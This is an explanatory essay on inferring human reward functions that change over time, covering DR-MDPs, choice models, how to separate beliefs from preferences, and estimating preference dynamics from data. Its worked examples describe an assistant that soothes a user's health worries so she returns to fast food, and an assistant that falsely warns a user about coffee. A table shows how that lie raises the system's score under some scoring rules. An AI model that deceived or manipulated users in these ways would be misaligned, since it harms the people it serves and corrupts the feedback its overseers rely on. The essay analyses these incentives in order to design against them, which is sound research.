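# Learning human reward functions and how they change: what data can and cannot settle

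## What is a human reward function, and what does it mean for it to change?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system uses what a person does or says to infer a function that scores outcomes as that person would. The system then chooses actions that score well. Most methods treat the function as fixed, but people change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with a case where this matters. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food.

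Alice has now given the assistant two instructions, and the first was about the second. To decide which one it should follow, we first need to know what changed. She may care less about her health than she did, she may care just as much but have had good news from her doctor, or she may just be hungry.

Carroll and colleagues also give a darker version, in which the assistant's developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries about health worked better than continually encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, she goes back to fast food, and she is sincerely content. In this version, the system that learns what Alice wants also influences what she wants.

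### Decisions in steps

The usual model of a decision that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard. An MDP has four parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$ that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

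Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the example. The state is the temperature of the room, say 65°F. The actions are heater on and heater off. The transition function is the physics of a room that warms with the heater on and cools with it off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. A rule for choosing actions, such as "on below 70, off otherwise", is a policy, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over the $H$ steps that the problem lasts:

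$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Because a policy is judged by the sum of its rewards, it can include a bad step now that leads to better ones later. In chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, a player who gives up a queen and goes on to win still receives the full reward of 1.

Programmers write the reward functions for thermostats and chess programs, but nobody can write one down for most of what people want from a machine. A reward function for scrambling an egg, for example, would have to give the robot a number for each moment of the task.

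### Learning the reward from a person

One approach is to watch people who already do the task and infer a reward function that would explain their behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, in 2000. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to fit a model of how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

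Another way is to ask people to compare behaviours. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person looks at two short stretches of a program's behaviour and says which is better, and the program fits a reward function to the answers. Developers of language models applied the same idea to pairs of written replies. This became reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert describes as one of several stages in training today's models.

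*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the person sees both options, but in a demonstration the options are all the courses of action the person could have taken. Nobody lists these, so the designer has to assume what they were and may assume wrongly. The paper also treats switching a robot off as a choice, in which the person prefers what the robot has done so far, followed by nothing, to what it was about to do.

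To get from choices back to rewards, a method needs a choice model, an assumed rule that links what a person prefers to what they choose. The usual one is Boltzmann choice. If the options $C$ have rewards $r(c)$, the person picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better option. Suppose a salad is worth 2 to Alice and a burger 1, with $\beta = 1$. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so she orders the salad with probability 7.39/10.11, or 73%, and the burger with probability 27%. At $\beta = 3$ the split is 95 to 5. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit she always takes the better option. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference enters. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text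 on the theory of deep learning, points out for the two-option case, the zero point of a reward learned in this way is arbitrary.

To infer a reward function from choices, the system applies the formula in reverse. Suppose it starts with even odds on two hypotheses, either that Alice values salad at 2 and burgers at 1, or the other way round. Each salad she orders multiplies the odds in favour of the salad hypothesis by $e \approx 2.7$, so after three salads the odds are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. If she then orders three burgers, each one divides the odds by the same factor, and after six meals they are even again. A person who saw three salads followed by three burgers would at least suspect that something about Alice had changed. The calculation cannot detect this because it assumes one reward function throughout, which makes the order of her choices irrelevant.

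A separate weakness of the Boltzmann model is that it treats people's mistakes as random noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that random noise does not cover the ways people fall short of their own aims, and Carroll and colleagues call the model plainly wrong. People often give feedback without the relevant facts, and they repeat the same mistakes. When the choice model has no term for a repeated mistake, the method records the mistake as a preference. Still, Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model as the least committal assumption about someone who settles for choices that are good enough on average, which is a good reason to use it when nothing better is known.

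### A reward function for each state of mind

Lambert notes that reinforcement learning was developed with reward functions that always return the same number for the same state and action, whereas human preferences drift. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people rated everyday preferences on a seven-point scale over 13 weeks. In each round, they also named a new experience they had planned and six preferences it might affect, then rated those six again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by three points or more, a large shift for two weeks. But participants chose those preferences because they thought the event might affect them, so the figure doesn't show how fast preferences change in general.

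Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to make room for such movement. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts, written $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of external states $s$, the features of the world outside the person that matter to the decision. For Alice's assistant these might include the time of day and what is in the fridge.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states $\theta$. A cognitive state is everything inside the person that affects how they rate events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Where it ends and the external state begins is open to dispute.
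- $A$ is the set of things the system can do: place the order, refuse it, remind Alice of her diet, reassure her.
- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that the world moves to $s'$ and the person moves to $\theta'$, given where both were and what the system did.
- $\{R_\theta\}$ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state in $\Theta$.

An ordinary MDP is the special case in which $\Theta$ has a single member.

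The transition function is joint because the world and the person can move together. A burger arrives, Alice enjoys it, and she worries a little less about the next one. Summing over the external states leaves the part that concerns her alone:

$$P(\theta' \mid s, \theta, a) = \sum_{s'} T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

These probabilities are the preference dynamics. They are conditioned on the action $a$, which is how the model represents influence. With made-up numbers, a worried Alice might have a 5% chance of being relaxed about food next week if the assistant reminds her of her diet, and a 30% chance if it reassures her. Li and colleagues also write the reward as depending on the user's current state, but in their model only life events change that state, and the assistant does not affect it.

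The family $\{R_\theta\}$ is the bigger departure from the ordinary model. The same step can have different rewards in two cognitive states, so $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ need not equal $R_{\theta'}(s, a, s')$. For example, worried Alice might score a burger order −5 and relaxed Alice might score the same order on the same evening +5, with the fridge, the burger and the assistant's action identical, and neither score would be a mismeasurement of the other.

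Each reward function in the family also scores every step, including steps that take place while the person is in some other state of mind. Worried Alice has a view about the burgers that relaxed Alice will eat next month, and her original request expressed that view. A single reward function with Alice's mood added to the state variables would lose it, because each step would get only one number, most naturally the score from whatever mood she was in at the time. The DR-MDP keeps both scores but does not specify which one the system should act on.

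### Whatever the best method would infer

Carroll and colleagues offer a working definition, which they label informal, of $R_\theta$ for an actual person. It is what the best existing reward learning method would infer about how the person, in their present cognitive state $\theta$, would rate any possible step.

Under this definition, it is hard to deny that reward functions change, because running the same method on the same person 80 years apart would almost certainly give different outputs. The definition also implies that a reward function contains more than preferences in the everyday sense, since it includes whatever the method fails to separate out. For example, existing methods can infer that people want clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. This is why Carroll and colleagues refer to cognitive states rather than just preferences.

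An apparent change in someone's reward function can disappear when we use a better method to infer it. Suppose Alice wants breakfast at eight but turns it down at nine, having eaten. With a crude method, we would infer that she had stopped liking breakfast within the hour. A method that includes fullness as an input can explain both choices with one stable reward function. Similarly, if Alice orders a burger after good news from her doctor, a method that models her beliefs separately can attribute the choice to the news, with no change in how much she cares about her health. Carroll and colleagues think that changes in hunger and corrections to beliefs should generally not count as changes in the reward function.

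A person's reward function can also appear to change when only their skill has improved. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still learning how to get what they want. Their behaviour changes as they improve, but their reward function stays the same. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person already acts nearly optimally, so it could treat their early mistakes as evidence of what they wanted. The paper models the improvement explicitly and proves that a method can then recover the fixed reward with guaranteed accuracy in some settings, but that no such guarantee is possible in others.

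Carroll and colleagues expect that a good deal of change in reward functions would remain, or at least appear to remain, even with a very good method, because they see no practical way to disentangle everything that influences a person's feedback. This is a judgement about the field's prospects, which they do not prove.

If a person's reward function is defined as whatever the best method infers, then the best method cannot be wrong about it. The same behaviour might also count as a change of reward function one year and a change of belief the next, after somebody publishes a better method. The definition is most useful for comparisons. If the same method gives different results on two runs with ample data, something in the person has changed, even if the results don't show what.

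### Two things to learn

Carroll and colleagues assume throughout their analysis that the reward functions and their dynamics are known, but acknowledge that in practice a system would have to learn them. Learning the reward functions and learning the dynamics are separate tasks. The reward functions describe how worried Alice, or relaxed Alice, would rate any given order. An interviewer could learn a fair amount about her current reward function in an afternoon by asking her to compare meals. The preference dynamics describe how worried Alice changes after a month of reassurance. More questions about meals that afternoon wouldn't reveal this. Someone has to observe what happens to her, or to people enough like her, under more than one course of action by the assistant. An assistant could know both of Alice's reward functions exactly and still not know that its own reassurance turns one Alice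 into the other.

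## What belongs to the person's cognitive state, and what to the outside world?

Before an assistant can learn Alice's reward functions or how they change, its designer has to choose the variables. In the breakfast example, suppose Alice nearly always accepts when she is hungry and usually declines when she is full. The designer could include hunger in the cognitive state θ, so that Alice has different reward functions when she is hungry and when she is full. Or the designer could make hunger an input to a single reward function, along with the time of day and the contents of the fridge.

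Her behaviour fits both models equally well. Let declining be worth 0. In the first model, two reward functions score the breakfast:

$$R_{\text{hungry}}(\text{breakfast}) = 3, \qquad R_{\text{full}}(\text{breakfast}) = -1$$

In the second, one reward function has an extra input:

$$R(\text{hungry}, \text{breakfast}) = 3, \qquad R(\text{full}, \text{breakfast}) = -1$$

Under Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$, both models predict that Alice accepts 95% of the time when hungry and 27% of the time when full. Any record of her answers is equally probable under either, so observing more of her choices would not distinguish the models. Data on how her hunger changes would not help either, because the transition function covers $s$ and $\theta$ jointly, and moving hunger from one to the other only relabels it.

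As with Alice's worry about burgers, only the model with hunger in θ lets a system use hungry Alice's reward function to score a breakfast that arrives when she is full. If hunger is instead part of the circumstances, feeding Alice does not change her reward function.

Hunger is inside Alice's body in both models, so the boundary of the body does not separate her cognitive state from the outside world. The designer has to decide which internal changes give her a different reward function and which only change the inputs to the same one. Carroll and colleagues decline to settle this in general and leave it to the best learning method. But a method can separate out hunger only if somebody has given it a measure of hunger and specified how to use it, so somebody still has to make the choice at an earlier step.

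### Hunger and satiation

Some evidence suggests that hunger is more than a circumstance like the weather. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen had people choose between healthy and unhealthy snacks a week ahead. How hungry they were when they chose had a significant effect on what they picked. If hunger were only a circumstance, their choices should have depended on how hungry they would be next week. Their present hunger instead affected how they viewed a future meal, as a cognitive state does in a DR-MDP.

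A mistaken forecast could also explain the choice of snacks. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) argues that people exaggerate how closely their future preferences will resemble their present ones. A hungry person with a single, fixed reward function would choose the same snacks if they wrongly expected to be just as hungry next week.

Carroll and colleagues take their term for bodily states such as hunger, "visceral factors", from George Loewenstein and Erik Angner. In an earlier paper, *Out of Control* (1996), Loewenstein grants that one could formally treat visceral factors as inputs into tastes, but thinks this would hide several real differences. Hunger changes within hours, follows predictably from going without food, and has no lasting effect on a person's dispositions, whereas tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection.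 Visceral factors also depend on the brain's chemical regulation of the body, while tastes depend on information stored in memory.

Loewenstein's other difference between hunger and tastes matters most for an assistant. If Alice eats the same food either way, it is obvious whether she would be better off hungry or full, but whether she would be better off with different tastes is, in Loewenstein's words, "an abstract philosophical question". If hunger counted as part of her reward function, anyone who cooked for her would be changing that function, and a designer who wanted to prevent manipulation would have to make an exception for cooking.

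This is a good case for treating hunger as a circumstance, but not everyone does. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems shape preferences, lists hunger and arousal among the things that make preferences change. Satiation can also last for years, as when someone avoids a song they have played too often. In such cases, the speed of the change doesn't help much in deciding whether to treat satiation as a circumstance or as part of the person's cognitive state.

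### Moods and cravings

Loewenstein puts moods, emotions, pain and drug cravings in the same class as hunger. The same arguments apply to a bad mood that lifts after a night's sleep, but they are weaker for a low mood that lasts months or an addiction that has built up over years.

Whether the designer counts a mood as part of the person's cognitive state also determines how we judge the assistant's conduct. So far, we have treated worried Alice and relaxed Alice as two cognitive states, each with its own reward function. An assistant that soothes Alice's worry has comforted her if the worry is a passing mood, but it has changed her aims if the worry is part of how much she cares about her health, and a single conversation could do both.

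Treating craving as a circumstance instead of as part of θ doesn't solve the problem. Loewenstein retells the case of a former heroin addict who, after a long time without the drug, rushed out to find some even though he knew it was disastrous for him. Suppose that during cravings he takes heroin 95% of the time when he can get it. With $\beta = 1$, his choices then imply that heroin's reward is about 3 higher than that of abstaining. Supplying the drug during a craving therefore scores well whether the model includes craving in θ, so that his reward function changes when he craves heroin, or gives him a single reward function that favours heroin whenever he craves it.

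The designer could instead put the craving in the choice model. Heroin might be worth −5 to him throughout, with the craving adding 8 when he chooses, without being part of what he wants. The sum is still 3, so the predicted choices are the same. His testimony that he knew it was a mistake supports this version, but a method that learns only from choices would not use it.

Tastes and visceral factors also influence each other. In Loewenstein's example, a taste for barbecued chicken may be why the smell makes somebody hungry, and eating it then strengthens the taste. A designer who separates the two when modeling a single meal would still have to let them interact when modeling a year of meals.

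### Habits and skills

Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes hardly change and barely differ between people. When behaviour changes, they wanted economists to look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly understood, rather than in the reward function.

Music was one of their test cases. Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answered that what people value is the appreciation of music, $M$, which they produce from listening time $t_m$ and accumulated skill $S_m$:

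$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M = f(t_m, S_m)$$

Here $Z$ is everything else they enjoy, and $U$ never changes. Skill grows with past listening. If an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and gives the same person two units a year later, each unit now takes half an hour instead of an hour, so it is no surprise if they choose more of it. Stigler and Becker called such accumulated experience consumption capital.

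For heroin they assumed the opposite, that past euphoria reduces the capital, so each further unit of euphoria takes more of the drug. If users are unwilling to give up much euphoria as this happens, their heroin use rises while the euphoria they get from it falls. They also treated habits as a kind of capital, since people invest in knowing their surroundings and in skills for coping with them. Older people may then adapt less to a new environment than young people with identical tastes, because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ways.

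Skill is part of the person, but this model puts it outside $U$, along with prices. That seems right for a piano pupil, who may practise more as the pieces get easier without wanting anything different. It is less obvious that the effects of choosing belong outside $U$. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after picking it, and the rejected one less, most often when their first preference was weak or uncertain. A single choice gives people little practice, but some of the researchers explain the effect as people learning about their own preferences, which would again leave their underlying tastes unchanged.

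Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and asked readers to judge it by its results. One result is that the time people spend on music is more likely to rise with exposure if demand for musical appreciation responds strongly to its cost. But such predictions depend on particular assumptions about capital and demand as well as on fixed tastes, so when a prediction fails, an economist can revise those assumptions and keep the tastes fixed. Stigler and Becker also judged usefulness as economists who want to explain markets, and a model that forecasts cigarette sales well might be a poor guide to whether an assistant should buy somebody cigarettes.

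### Beliefs and attention

Learning that a berry is safe rather than poisonous changes what a person eats but not what they want from eating. Stigler and Becker treated advertising the same way, as something that leads people to believe, correctly or incorrectly, that they get more out of a product. Many economists distinguish between fixed preferences over outcomes and changeable beliefs about which actions lead to them.

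*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) gives several reasons why new information cannot explain every change of preference. A person who learns by Bayes' rule can only come to believe things to which they already gave some probability. Learning also rules possibilities out for good, so it cannot easily explain why somebody switches back and forth between the same two preferences, unless the model has an enormous number of finely divided outcomes. Some people also plan around changes in their own preferences. For example, a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he predicts that he would prefer to drink once inside. He would have no reason to guard against this change if it could come only from a change in his beliefs.

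Behaviour can be evidence against some ways of separating a person's cognitive state from the outside world. Repeated switching and self-binding are hard to explain with a model in which only beliefs change, though neither shows what changes instead.

Dietrich and List suggest that it is attention. In their model, a person attends to some properties of the options and ignores the rest, and ranks combinations of properties by a fixed "weighing relation". Take four cakes, which may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. A person might always rank the combinations like this:

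$$\{\text{sweet, healthy}\} > \{\text{healthy}\} > \{\text{sweet}\} > \{\,\}$$

A person who is thinking about both health and sweetness might prefer a plain healthy cake to a sweet unhealthy one. If they stop thinking about health, only sweetness counts and the preference reverses, even though what they know about the cakes hasn't changed. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) express the same idea by making preferences depend on which reasons move a person and how the person weighs them together.

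This could well describe Alice, who might always rank health above taste and still order a burger when her health isn't on her mind. Her reward function has changed if we define it as her ranking of meals, but not if we define it as her weighing relation. Dietrich and List show that one can rewrite their model with fixed preferences over the options as the person perceives them, so that only perception changes. They think the choice between the two versions is partly "in the eye of the beholder", although psychological evidence may eventually favour one.

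To test the model, a researcher has to add assumptions about which properties people can attend to, which situations bring those properties to mind, or how people weigh them. For example, if nobody can attend to more than three properties at once, a person can sort options into at most eight grades at any one time. An experimenter could check that limit, but the result would not settle whether attention belongs in θ.

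### Values

Values are the best candidates for a real change of reward. Pettigrew (2021) writes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that nearly everyone's values change during their life. The change may be sudden or gradual, and come from within, from outside forces or from nothing in particular. By Loewenstein's tests, a person who comes to care more about family than career has had a change of taste, because eating a meal or correcting a false belief will not reverse it.

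Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, applies the economists' method even to virtue, using a model in the style of Becker that treats virtue as human capital, a tool rather than a taste. On this view, somebody who has become more honest may have the same aims as before and better means of reaching them. If a designer treated every kind of change this way, $\Theta$ would have one member and nobody's reward function would ever change. The model could still fit all the behaviour, but it could not represent Alice's first request, in which she objected in advance to what she might later want.

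Kanwal and Tran instead divide θ more finely, into four layers of preference: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to something else, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Alice might want a burger, aim to eat salads to lose weight, think of herself as someone who keeps her resolutions, and value being well enough to look after her children. Whether her reward function has changed is then a question about each layer.

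A layered model is closer to how people talk about changing their minds, but choices alone can't identify the layers. Suppose the layers add up. If a burger scores +3 on Alice's wants and −2 on her values, the total is +1. If it later scores +2 and −1, the total is still +1, and she orders burgers exactly as often as before, even though she now wants them less and cares less about her health. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to represent the layers. They propose measuring the conflict between them, for instance by comparing the actions each layer would produce alone, but a system would first have to know what those actions are.

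### A false warning about coffee

Kanwal and Tran also give beliefs a variable of their own. In their model, the world $x$, the preferences $\theta$ and the beliefs $b$ change together, depending on the system's action $a$ and on the way $m$ that it presents information and choices:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

The system observes neither $\theta$ nor $b$ and has to infer both from what the person does and says. Behaviour alone is often not enough to do this.

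Nora has coffee most mornings and tea on the others. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that people who prefer coffee usually do so for some property of it, such as the taste or the caffeine. Nora likes the taste. One day, her assistant falsely tells her that coffee is damaging her heart. She believes it and mostly switches to tea.

Model A has no belief variable. It has two reward functions. The first scores coffee 2 points above tea, and the second scores it 2 points below. In this model, the warning changed her reward function from the first to the second.

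In Model B, Nora's reward function stays the same. She gets 2 points from the taste of coffee and would lose 4 if it harmed her. If $b$ is the probability she assigns to coffee being harmful, coffee is worth $2 - 4b$ more to her than tea. The warning raises $b$ from 0 to 1, so the difference falls from 2 to −2.

At $\beta = 1$, both models predict that Nora chooses coffee 88% of the time before the warning and 12% after it. If she had only half believed the warning, Model B would put the difference in expected reward between the drinks at 0, and Model A could match that with a third reward function. No record of her drinks so far favours either model.

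If somebody tells her the truth and she believes it, Model B predicts that she will go back to choosing coffee 88% of the time. Model A has no data on corrections, and if its designer assumes that new reward functions last, it predicts 12%. An experiment could decide between these predictions, but either model could be adjusted slightly to fit the result. If she returned to coffee, the designer of Model A could add that corrections restore the old reward function. If she stayed with tea, the designer of Model B could suppose that she doubted the correction.

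The repaired models would still differ about the mornings in between. In Model A, Nora wanted tea and got it, whereas in Model B she wanted a drink she enjoyed that would not harm her, and the lie kept her from having it.

This affects what a system can gain by lying. Suppose the assistant can supply only tea, and its score each morning is how much better tea is for Nora than coffee.

| How the designer scores the tea | Without the lie | After the lie |
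|---|---|---|
| Model A, by Nora's reward function that morning | −2 | +2 |
| Model B, by what Nora believes about coffee | −2 | +2 |
| Model B, by the facts about coffee | −2 | −2 |

Over 30 mornings, the lie raises the score from −60 to +60 under either of the first two rules. Giving beliefs their own variable therefore doesn't remove the incentive to lie unless the designer also decides to score by the facts. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that modelling beliefs separately still requires a normative stance. They mention scoring every step as the person would under "correct" beliefs as one way to stop a system from benefiting from deceit. Stigler and Becker's account of advertising resembles the middle row, because they count what consumers think they are getting from a product.

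Model A could also make the lie worthless by always scoring with the reward function Nora had before the warning. But suppose the warning were true because Nora has a heart condition that makes coffee dangerous. Her choices would have changed in the same way, and Model A has no variable that differs between a true warning and a false one. It would still score tea at −2, so an assistant that could supply either drink would do best by giving her coffee. Model B, which scores by the facts, would score tea at +2 whether or not anyone had warned her.

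Model B, however, needs a source of facts. For coffee's effect on the heart, there is medical evidence. For Nora's beliefs about whether her friends like her, or whether there is a God who forbids caffeine, somebody would have to decide what counts as correct, and in practice the system might treat its own opinion as the truth. An assistant that mistakenly judged coffee to be dangerous would score her tea at +2 and count its false warning as a success.

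## What would a full learning procedure need?

After deciding which variables belong to θ, a designer still has to learn the reward functions and the preference dynamics from data. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues outline a way to learn both, called Algorithm 1, but they did not run it. It is a high-level sketch of a few lines, so its assumptions are easy to find.

The algorithm needs a set of people, each of whom is currently in some situation $s$ and some cognitive state θ. It also needs a set of trajectories, which record how people's situations and cognitive states changed over time and what the system did at each step. It then builds the model as follows:

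1. List every cognitive state that someone in the set is currently in. The list becomes $\Theta$.
2. For each θ on the list, find everyone who is in that state and run reward learning on the group as if it were one person. This gives $\hat{R}_\theta$.
3. Estimate the transition function $\hat{T}$ from the trajectories.

Carroll and colleagues don't specify a method for step 3, but the simplest is to count. If $N(\cdot)$ is the number of times that a combination appears in the trajectories, then

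$$\hat{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a) = \frac{N(s, \theta, a, s', \theta')}{N(s, \theta, a)}$$

In one of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would leave her energised. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she does when she is energised. To learn this, Algorithm 1 would run reward learning separately on people who are tired today and people who are energised today. It would then check the trajectories for how often tired people became energised after a nudge.

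This approach doesn't require anyone to observe Diana in every state of mind, because strangers can supply the reward functions for states she isn't in. But it works only if the strangers resemble her in the relevant ways.

### Putting people into groups

Step 2 requires knowing each person's cognitive state, θ, which in practice would have to come from a questionnaire, a sensor or an interview. The closest existing work that Carroll and colleagues know of is a set of simulated experiments from 2022. These experiments instead infer θ from each user's history, but they assume that the link between θ and the reward function is already known.

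If a group mixes several cognitive states, reward learning blends them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data. They prove that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often each one beats the others.

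For example, suppose 60% of a group are worried about their health and rank salad above soup and soup above burgers. The other 40% are relaxed and rank soup above burgers and burgers above salad. If everyone picks the meal they prefer and each pair comes up equally often, soup wins 70% of its comparisons, salad 60% and burgers 20%. The learned reward function therefore ranks soup first, salad second and burgers last, a ranking that no one in the group has.

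The designer could avoid blending by defining cognitive states more finely, but the states must still be coarse enough for different people to share. If θ contained everything that affects how a person rates events, hardly any two people would have the same θ, so most groups would have one member. Carroll and colleagues require people to share a state only as far as their reward functions depend on it. But step 3 also uses θ to predict change, which may require more detail. Two people might rate every meal alike today but respond differently to a month of reassurance, because one of them has already had a heart attack.

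The labels also have to mean the same thing throughout the data, which is hard to ensure when the data come from several studies. HeartSteps, a smartphone app that suggests physical activity, has been tested in several trials. According to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026), the trials' questionnaires overlap but differ in wording and answer scales, so the trials share no fixed set of features.

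### When some labels are wrong

Wrong labels distort the dynamics as well as the reward functions. Suppose a nudge makes a tired person energised with probability 0.8 and always leaves an energised person energised. A trainer nudges 1,000 people, half of them tired and half energised. A questionnaire labels everyone before and after, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

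Before the nudge, 400 of the 500 tired people get the label "tired", and so do 100 of the 500 energised people. The nudge energises 320 of those 400, and the other 100 were energised already. Of the 500 people whose first label was "tired", 420 are now energised and 80 are tired. The second questionnaire correctly labels 336 of the 420 as energised, and wrongly gives the same label to 16 of the 80. The estimated probability that a nudge energises a tired person is therefore

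$$\frac{336 + 16}{500} = 0.704$$

instead of 0.8. For people whose first label was "energised", the same calculation gives a 0.776 probability of staying energised, when the true figure is 1. The nudge appears to tire out more than a fifth of energised people, although it never does this. Collecting more data of the same kind would only make the wrong figures more precise.

The errors matter more when a system plans several steps ahead. A tired person who gets five nudges actually has less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of still being tired. A system that planned with the estimated probabilities would predict that about 24% of people are tired after five nudges, and about the same percentage after fifty.

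If the designer knows how often the labels are wrong, they can correct for it. Poterba and Summers (1986), in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, did this for a US employment survey. Interviewers contacted some people again about a week later and asked about the same week as before. Of those whose first answers classed them as unemployed, 16% gave second answers that classed them as outside the labour force. The survey showed 21% of unemployed people leaving the labour force from one month to the next, so error could account for much of that apparent movement. After correcting for these errors, Poterba and Summers concluded that the usual measures might understate how long unemployment lasts by as much as 80%.

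But the correction depends on the kind of errors people make. Feng, Hu and Sun (2025), in *A Generalized Model of Misclassification Errors and Labor Force Dynamics*, allowed for errors that persist over time, and for true changes that depend on more than a person's latest status. They concluded the opposite, that the raw data understate how much people move. In the nudge example, if the questionnaire mislabelled the same people both times, the estimate would be 0.64 instead of 0.704. A designer who knew only that 20% of labels were wrong wouldn't know which correction to make.

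### One set of dynamics for everyone

Step 3 pools everyone's trajectories, which assumes that people in the same situation and cognitive state respond to an action with the same probabilities. Suppose the labels are perfect, but a nudge energises 90% of tired people with probability 0.8 and the other 10% with probability only 0.1. The pooled estimate is 0.73, which is close for most people but far too high for the minority.

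*Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths* (2025) gives a limit on the extra error that the minority's data adds to the majority's estimate. Summed over all possible next states, this error is at most twice the minority's share of the observations from the starting state. In this example, the limit is 0.2 and the actual error is 0.14. No such limit applies to the estimate's error for the minority, whose dynamics could be almost anything.

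*Robustness, Generalizability, and Heterogeneity of Dynamic Networks of Psychopathology* (Jover Martínez, Waldorp and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much people differ. It uses data from 176 university students who answered up to eight surveys a day for 28 days, covering ten variables such as worry, self-esteem and concentration. For each student, it compares a model fitted freely to that student's data with one that used only the links found in the group as a whole. The group's links gave the better model for 73% of students under the strongest of three penalties for complexity, 7% under the middle penalty, and none under the weakest.

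The choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers say, so the study doesn't establish how many people share the same dynamics. But even the most favourable setting left out more than a quarter of the students. No system acted on the students, so the study also could not test whether they would respond alike to the same action.

People can even differ in the direction of an effect. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes work by Fisher and colleagues on fear and avoidance, in which a small portion of individuals appeared more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid. A shared model that predicted avoidance would get the direction wrong for them.

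A compromise is to start everyone from a shared estimate and correct it with each person's own data. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind designed for ADAPT, a nine-month trial due to begin in autumn 2026. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, an app decides whether to send a participant a suggestion to be active, with the aim of improving how they feel about exercise. The system learns the value of sending a suggestion in each state, without building the full transition function of Algorithm 1. It forms its first estimate from an earlier trial's data, then updates that estimate separately for each participant.

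Even so, part of the model has to be shared across people. One person supplies too little data to refit the formula that estimates how useful they find the suggestions, so the formula keeps its parameter values from the earlier trial.

### Three million transitions

Algorithm 1 also depends on coverage: the data must include everything the model has to describe. If nobody in the set of people is grieving, step 1 leaves grief out of $\Theta$, and step 2 learns no reward function for it. The trajectories might still show people entering grief in the past, and the model would then predict moves into a state for which it has no reward function.

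The trajectories also need to cover the different actions an assistant could take. If earlier assistants always reassured worried users, their records contain no evidence of what a reminder would have done. A designer can fix this by choosing actions partly at random. In ADAPT, the probability of sending a suggestion stays between 10% and 90% whenever the participant is available, so both sending and not sending keep appearing in the data.

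Covering the cognitive states is harder, because their number multiplies. Suppose θ consists of ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether the person is tired, worried or lonely. That gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cognitive states. With 20 situations and 5 actions, the number of cells to fill is

$$1{,}024 \times 20 \times 5 = 102{,}400$$

At 30 observations per cell, this takes 3,072,000 transitions, even if they fall evenly across the cells. The estimates would still be imprecise, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a probability near one half. Each cell also has 20,480 possible next combinations of situation and cognitive state, so 30 observations can describe it well only if a few of these are much more likely than the rest.

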